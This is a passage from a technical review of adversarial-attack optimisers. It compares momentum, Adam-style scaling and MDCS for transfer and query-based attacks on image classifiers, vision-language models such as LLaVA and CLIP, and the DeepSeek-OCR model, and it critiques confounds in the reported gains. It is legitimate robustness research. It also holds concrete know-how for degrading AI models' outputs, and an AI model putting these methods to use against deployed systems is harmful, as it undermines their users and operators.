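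A fair test of the second moment would give Adam and sign steps the same loss, starting points and number of passes. It would tune both over the same step lengths and schedules, using images outside the test set, and would return the best image found instead of the last one. The Adam attack would update the perturbation directly and start with a step long enough to cross the box. Sample size would also limit what the test could show. Yamamura and colleagues, like most researchers, used 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet. At those sizes, Auto-PGD's gain of 0.23 points over constant steps on CIFAR-10 is 23 images, and a lead of 0.1 points on ImageNet is five images.

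## Attack strength when the target model cannot be inspected

Auto-PGD loses its advantage when the attacker has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate and try it on another model. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, perturbations computed on ResNet-34 fooled Inception-v3 on 20.5% of images with PGD, 20.8% with Auto-PGD, 20.7% with the full AutoAttack and 36.8% with MI-FGSM. All four attacks fooled the surrogate on at least 98.7% of images, so the difference comes almost entirely from which perturbations each attack found.

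### Why a better fit to the surrogate can transfer worse

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* compares a transfer attack to training a network. The perturbation corresponds to the weights, the surrogate to the training data and the target to the test data. An attack that keeps raising the surrogate's loss can overfit the surrogate, just as a network can overfit its training data when trained for too long.

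The surrogate's gradient combines directions that would mislead most classifiers with directions specific to its own weights. The cross-entropy gradient is near its largest once the surrogate misclassifies the input, so the attack keeps changing the perturbation. These later steps cannot raise the success rate on the surrogate, and some of them undo changes that would have fooled other models.

The same paper's results fit this account. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16 levels, one-step FGSM fooled that model on 72.2% of images and ten-step I-FGSM on 100%. On Inception-v4, FGSM did better, fooling the model on 32.1% of images compared with 27.5% for I-FGSM. Across four surrogates and six targets each, FGSM transferred better in 21 of 24 cases, including all 12 with an adversarially trained target.

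More iterations can weaken a transfer attack. *The Power of Decaying Steps* attacked Inception-v3 through a ResNet-50 surrogate at ε = 16/255, and I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty. MI-FGSM also became less successful in longer runs. Its success rate at ten steps was 36.3%, about the same as I-FGSM's at two. Much of momentum's advantage in a ten-step comparison may therefore come from running I-FGSM for too many steps, although MI-FGSM might also do better with fewer.

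Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation, because the step length usually changes with the number of steps. If each of T steps has length ε/T, a coordinate whose gradient sign is random from step to step ends at a root-mean-square distance of ε/√T from its start. That is 0.71ε for two steps and 0.22ε for twenty. Longer runs therefore perturb such coordinates less, and Dong and colleagues had suggested that larger perturbations transfer better. An experiment could separate the two effects by fixing the step length, using projection to keep the perturbation within ε, and varying only the number of steps.

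### The gain from momentum and the gain from scaling

The AdaMI experiments use 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 8/255, ten steps and a ResNet-34 surrogate. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its last column averages all seven targets. These include two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and two robustly trained models.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ViT-S | Swin-T | Mean of seven targets |
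|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20.5 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| Auto-PGD | 20.8 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| I-FGSM | 20.6 | 8.6 | 13.5 | 13.9 |
| AdaGrad | 21.4 | 8.9 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 36.8 | 17.4 | 26.0 | 27.0 |
| AdaMI-G | 37.8 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 27.0 |
| AdaMI | 38.4 | 19.1 | 28.0 | 28.9 |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM gained 13.1 points on average. Replacing MI-FGSM's sign with AdaMI's second moment gained another 1.9 points, while replacing I-FGSM's sign with AdaGrad's divisor gained 1.0 over I-FGSM. AdaMI-G, which divides by the size of past raw gradients, gained nothing on average over MI-FGSM, possibly in part because its numerator and denominator are on different scales.

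On Inception-v3, AdaMI leads MI-FGSM by 1.6 points, or 16 images. The comparison also slightly favours AdaMI, because the experimenters chose its decay rate β by grid search, with transfer success as one criterion, but kept MI-FGSM at its standard settings. AdaMI also takes longer early steps because it lacks bias correction, which could account for some of the gain.

The paper reports rates of 47.2% for MI-FGSM and 51.5% for AdaMI on DenseNet-121, but another of its tables gives the same two rates for VGG-16, so one of the labels is probably wrong. Without the DenseNet-121 column, momentum gains 11.6 points and AdaMI another 1.5.

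The gain from scaling depends on the surrogate. The next table averages success over seven targets for each one.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | AdaMI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 3.8 |
| VGG-16 | 24.0 | 26.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 29.2 | 31.3 | 2.1 |
| ViT-S | 33.2 | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Visformer-S | 33.4 | 34.6 | 1.2 |
| Swin-T | 22.9 | 23.3 | 0.4 |

AdaMI had the higher rate in 36 of these 42 comparisons. Four of the six exceptions used the Swin-T surrogate, where AdaMI's rate was lower on more targets than it was higher.

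The same divisor usually added less to stronger attacks. With the ResNet-34 surrogate, it added between 0.3 and 0.5 points to three refinements of MI-FGSM (VMI, IE and PGN), but 2.0 points to NCS, which samples gradients at points around the current image. VMI, IE and PGN had average success rates between 32% and 48%, so their small gains don't fit the explanation in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that marginal gains are partly due to attacks already being near their ceiling.

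AdaMI may also do worse than MI-FGSM in very short runs, according to the paper, because MI-FGSM's step of ε/T is then longer than AdaMI's base step of ε/10. AdaMI's extra arithmetic adds little time. A timed run took 23.8 seconds, compared with 20.9 for MI-FGSM.

Against an adversarially trained target, the choice of optimiser made almost no difference. Success rates were 32.1% for I-FGSM, 32.9% for MI-FGSM and 33.0% for AdaMI, though these may include images that the target misclassifies without any attack. When the only defence was JPEG compression of the input, momentum raised the success rate from 30.9% to 61.5%, and AdaMI raised it to 62.8%.

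### Earlier Adam-style transfer attacks

Results for the 2020 attack AI-FGM showed a similar ranking, with a larger gain from Adam. On transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, MI-FGSM scored 54.3% and AI-FGM 60.7%. Over all 24 transfer cases in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, MI-FGSM averaged 19.6 points higher than I-FGSM and 3.3 points lower than AI-FGM.

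Those 3.3 points cannot be attributed to the second moment alone, because AI-FGM's steps also start out longer than MI-FGSM's and shrink during the run. The paper also varied both decay rates and found that transfer success depended more on β₁, which controls momentum, than on β₂, which controls the second moment.

In runs of one to twenty steps, all the iterative attacks on Inception-v4, including AI-FGM, succeeded less often as the number of steps grew, but AI-FGM succeeded more often than MI-FGSM at each length. It also did so at every budget from 1 to 30 levels, so it needed a smaller budget to reach a given success rate.

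The gain was larger when the attack used four surrogates together. The average success rate against three adversarially trained targets was 39.5% for MI-FGSM and 46.6% for AI-FGM. Replacing Nesterov momentum with Adam in an attack that combined input transformations raised success on the same targets from 54.4% to 65.1%. Some of that 10.7-point gain may reflect a weak baseline, because the Nesterov attack was weaker than MI-FGSM in the four-surrogate test (37.1%).

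Long and colleagues evaluated AdaMSI-FGM with 500 images on eight ImageNet classifiers, using each classifier as a surrogate and as a target. They present it as more successful than earlier attacks, but it was slightly less successful than MI-FGSM when the attacks had access to the target's own gradients.

### MDCS and the length of its steps

MDCS-MI, whose per-coordinate scale can only decrease, improves more on MI-FGSM than AdaMI does. The table lists MDCS-MI's transfer success from a ResNet-50 surrogate at ε = 16/255 with ten steps. Later papers call NCS "MEF".

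| Target | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MDCS-MI | MEF | MDCS-MEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 94.9 | 96.4 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 34.1 | 53.1 | 60.3 | 94.4 | 95.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 18.5 | 36.3 | 41.3 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| Visformer-S | 14.6 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| PiT-B | 11.8 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| ViT-B | 6.8 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 65.3 | 58.7 |
| Mean | 20.4 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 85.9 | 85.6 |

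Momentum added 14.8 points on average, and the MDCS rule added another 4.2. Nearly all of the MDCS gain came from the three convolutional networks and Visformer, a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers. On the two transformers, PiT-B and ViT-B, MDCS-MI gained less than a point.

For MEF, the rule reduced transfer to the same two transformers by 2.3 and 6.6 points, which cancelled the gains elsewhere. MDCS can therefore narrow the set of models on which a strong attack works, although *The Power of Decaying Steps* describes it as improving transferability across the board. The drop on ViT-B depends on the surrogate, since MDCS-MEF beat MEF on that target by 2.9 points when the surrogate was VGG-16. MDCS-MI beat MI-FGSM by a mean of 1.6 points with a VGG-16 surrogate and 4.6 points with a ViT-B one.

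These gains are hard to interpret because MDCS-MI's base step is γ times as long as MI-FGSM's, with γ chosen by grid search between 2 and 4. The longer step helped MDCS-MI, whose success rate rose with γ before levelling off at around 47%.

The longer steps seem to produce larger perturbations. Dai and colleagues gave each attack the same budget of 16 levels and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of the mean squared difference between the attacked and original images. It was 28.61 decibels for PGD, 26.92 for MI-FGSM and 25.57 for MDCS-MI, which correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 9.5, 11.5 and 13.4 levels. The change was about a sixth larger for MDCS-MI than for MI-FGSM, and that difference alone could improve transfer.

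Four attacks, run with the same surrogate, images and projection, would settle the question:

1. MI-FGSM with its usual step of ε/T.
2. MI-FGSM with a step of γε/T, for each γ in the same grid.
3. An attack that moves each coordinate by γε/T times its momentum, with the momentum clipped to between −1 and 1.
4. MDCS-MI.

The gap between attacks 1 and 2 measures the effect of longer steps. Attack 3 lets coordinates with small momentum take shorter steps but keeps no record of past momentum, so its gap from attack 2 measures the effect of those shorter steps. Only the gap between attacks 3 and 4 measures the effect of never letting the scale grow, the part that the convergence theory supports. The γ for each attack should be chosen on images outside the test set.

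Independent replication would also help, because the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Wei Tao co-wrote the papers on AdaMSI-FGM, AdaMI and MDCS, and also the 2026 study by Dai and colleagues, which reran MI-FGSM and MDCS-MI. That study reports average success rates of 42.86% for MI-FGSM and 46.66% for MDCS-MI over eight models, including the surrogate. If both attacks fooled the surrogate on every image, the averages over the seven real targets are 34.7% and 39.0%. The gain of 4.3 points is close to the 4.2 points first reported, but all four researchers who wrote the MDCS paper took part in the rerun, and it doesn't test the step length. A separate team found a gain from Adam with AI-FGM, but that is a different attack with its own step-length confound.

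### Vision-language models

*The Power of Decaying Steps* tested MDCS on four vision-language models that match pictures to captions: ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP. An attack succeeds if the correct match is no longer ranked first. The experiments started from three published attacks, SGA, DRA and SA-AET, which perturb both the image and the text and use PGD for the image.

Adding MDCS to these attacks raised the success rate in all 72 transfer comparisons on Flickr30K, a dataset of captioned photographs. The average gain was 4.4 points for SGA and 4.1 for both DRA and SA-AET. The largest gain for SA-AET came when the surrogate was the convolutional version of CLIP and the target was TCL, where the attack's success rate on retrieving captions for images rose from 25.18% to 33.40%. Gains were close to zero for transfer between ALBEF and TCL, where SA-AET already succeeded on more than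 96% of queries.

This is the best evidence that MDCS does more than lengthen the steps, because the stated settings give the attacks with and without MDCS the same base step of two levels, for a budget of eight. But PGD has no momentum, so if the MDCS versions also added momentum, which the MI-FGSM results suggest helps more, the experiment cannot show which change raised the success rate.

AdaMI and MDCS-MI both have white-box results for visual question answering on TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in images. The two papers report identical accuracies for PGD and MI-FGSM, so their new attacks can be compared. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, and a lower number means a stronger attack. In the rows marked "with text", the prompt also contains the text that a recognition program extracted from the image.

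| Model and prompt | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | MDCS-MI | AdaMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3 | 22.1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, with text | 58.5 | 37.5 | 37.2 | 35.4 | 33.4 |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9 | 26.1 | 26.0 | 22.8 | 21.5 |
| PrismVLM, with text | 61.9 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 24.5 |

Momentum accounted for most of the improvement in transfer attacks, but when the surrogate is the target, it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. AdaMI lowered it by a further 4.5 points and MDCS-MI by a further 2.4. In this setting, a better search still helps, but avoiding overfitting does not. The gains are larger than those on robust image classifiers, perhaps because PGD falls further short of the strongest possible attack on undefended vision-language models. Longer steps could also explain the gains of both attacks, since AdaMI starts with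 longer steps than MI-FGSM, and MDCS-MI has a longer base step if it kept its usual γ.

### Visible noise at equal success

Attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible their perturbations are, because the L-infinity limit doesn't restrict how many coordinates reach it. A common measure of visibility is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a neural network's features on two sets of images. Lower values mean the attacked images resemble the originals more closely.

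In the ResNet-34 experiments, FID was 11.7 for I-FGSM, 30.3 for MI-FGSM, 34.6 for AdaMI and 37.3 for AdaMI-G. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* calls AdaMI's images nearly equivalent to MI-FGSM's, although AdaMI's FID is 14% higher. Going from MI-FGSM to AdaMI added 2.3 units of FID for each point of transfer success gained. Going from I-FGSM to MI-FGSM added 1.4 units per point, and going from MI-FGSM to NCS added 1.2, at about 14 times the running time.

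Dai and colleagues argued that comparing attacks at a single budget can mislead. A weak attack's images look clean partly because the attack fails, and a strong attack could reach the same success rate with a smaller budget. They therefore varied the budget from 2 to 32 levels and compared image quality at equal success rates. At 16 levels, PGD's images look cleaner than those of the stronger attacks, but PGD succeeds on only about 32% of images. Stronger attacks reached that rate with much smaller budgets and better image quality. To reach about 50%, MI-FGSM needed 22 levels and MDCS-MEF needed six.

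At 16 levels, MDCS-MI beat MI-FGSM by 3.8 points of average success but was worse on all nine image-quality measures, including FID (73.3 against 59.9). MI-FGSM's average success was 42.86% at 16 levels and 49.75% at 22, so by linear interpolation it would match MDCS-MI's 46.66% at about 19.3 levels. If the perturbation grows in proportion to the budget, MI-FGSM's signal-to-noise ratio would then be about 25.3 decibels, close to MDCS-MI's 25.57. By this rough estimate, MDCS-MI has little advantage over MI-FGSM with three more levels of budget. A full budget sweep of both attacks would measure this directly.

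An attack can also transfer better while changing the image less. Adding Dai and colleagues' penalty on the largest |δᵢ| to MI-FGSM raised average success from 42.86% to 44.19% and improved all nine quality measures. The signal-to-noise ratio rose to 29.48 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8.6 levels instead of 11.5. Evidently, some of the coordinates that MI-FGSM pushes to the edge contribute nothing to transfer. When added to MDCS-MI, the penalty improved quality less and raised success by only 0.2 points.

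Dai and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each attack, using the same 1,000 images on which they report results, so the reported gains in quality are probably somewhat optimistic. They also acknowledge that the nine measures are not equivalent to human judgement.

### When the attacker has to estimate the gradient

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate, because they can estimate the gradient from the model's outputs and pass the estimate to any optimiser. These estimates are noisy, so Balles and Hennig's argument for shorter steps in uncertain coordinates applies directly. Adam might therefore help more here than in an attack with exact gradients.

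Sun and colleagues make this argument for their attack on the text-recognition model DeepSeek-OCR. Their loss is the similarity between the text that the model returns for the attacked page and the text it returned for the clean one, and the attack lowers it. At each iteration they draw q = 4 random directions u, each with an independent Gaussian entry for every coordinate, and query the model at x + δ + hu and x + δ − hu. The estimate is the average over the four directions of

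(L(x + δ + hu) − L(x + δ − hu)) / (2h) · u,

where h sets the size of the probe. Each iteration takes nine queries whatever the size of the image, and a full run of 20 iterations takes at most 181.

For a page image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which has n = 3 million coordinates, a gradient estimate from q = 4 directions typically has a cosine similarity of about √(q/n), or 0.001, with the true gradient. The estimated sign of an average coordinate is correct barely more often than chance. Averaging over iterations helps, but even if the gradient never changed, all 80 directions of a full run would raise the similarity only to about 0.005.

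The second moment has less to offer against this kind of noise than the argument suggests. If gᵢ is the true gradient in coordinate i, the expected square of the estimate there is

(‖g‖₂² + (q + 1)·gᵢ²)/q.

The first term is the same for every coordinate and much larger than the second. Even a coordinate whose gradient is 100 times the root-mean-square size has an expected square less than 2% above the others. Adam's v therefore estimates a noise level that all coordinates share, and its differences between coordinates over 20 iterations are mostly chance. Momentum still averages the noise, and dividing by √v still adjusts the overall step length when the loss changes faster or slower, though a single number for the whole image could make that adjustment. Per-coordinate scaling has more real differences to use when the noise varies between coordinates, as it can when an attack averages gradients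 over random batches of images.

Sun and colleagues' settings make the early steps especially noisy. They use a budget of eight levels and a learning rate of 0.03, or 7.65 levels. Adam's first step is a sign step, so the attack first moves nearly every coordinate to within half a level of its limit, in directions that are close to random. Gaussian noise at the same budget is therefore a necessary control.

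Their pilot does not settle the question, as no page met the success threshold. They write that Adam greatly stabilises the search under noisy estimates, but they have not finished any comparison of optimisers. The planned baseline is SPSA, an older method that also perturbs all coordinates at once. Results for SPSA and the noise controls are pending. The strongest case was a demonstration page outside the pilot. Its similarity fell to 0.057, just above the 0.05 success threshold, and the output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model repeated itself.

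A comparison with SPSA alone might not isolate Adam's effect either, if the two attacks also estimate the gradient differently. A direct test would fix the estimator and the number of queries, and compare a sign step on the momentum, Adam, and Adam with v replaced by its average over the whole image. If the two versions of Adam performed equally well, the benefit would come from momentum and the overall step length.
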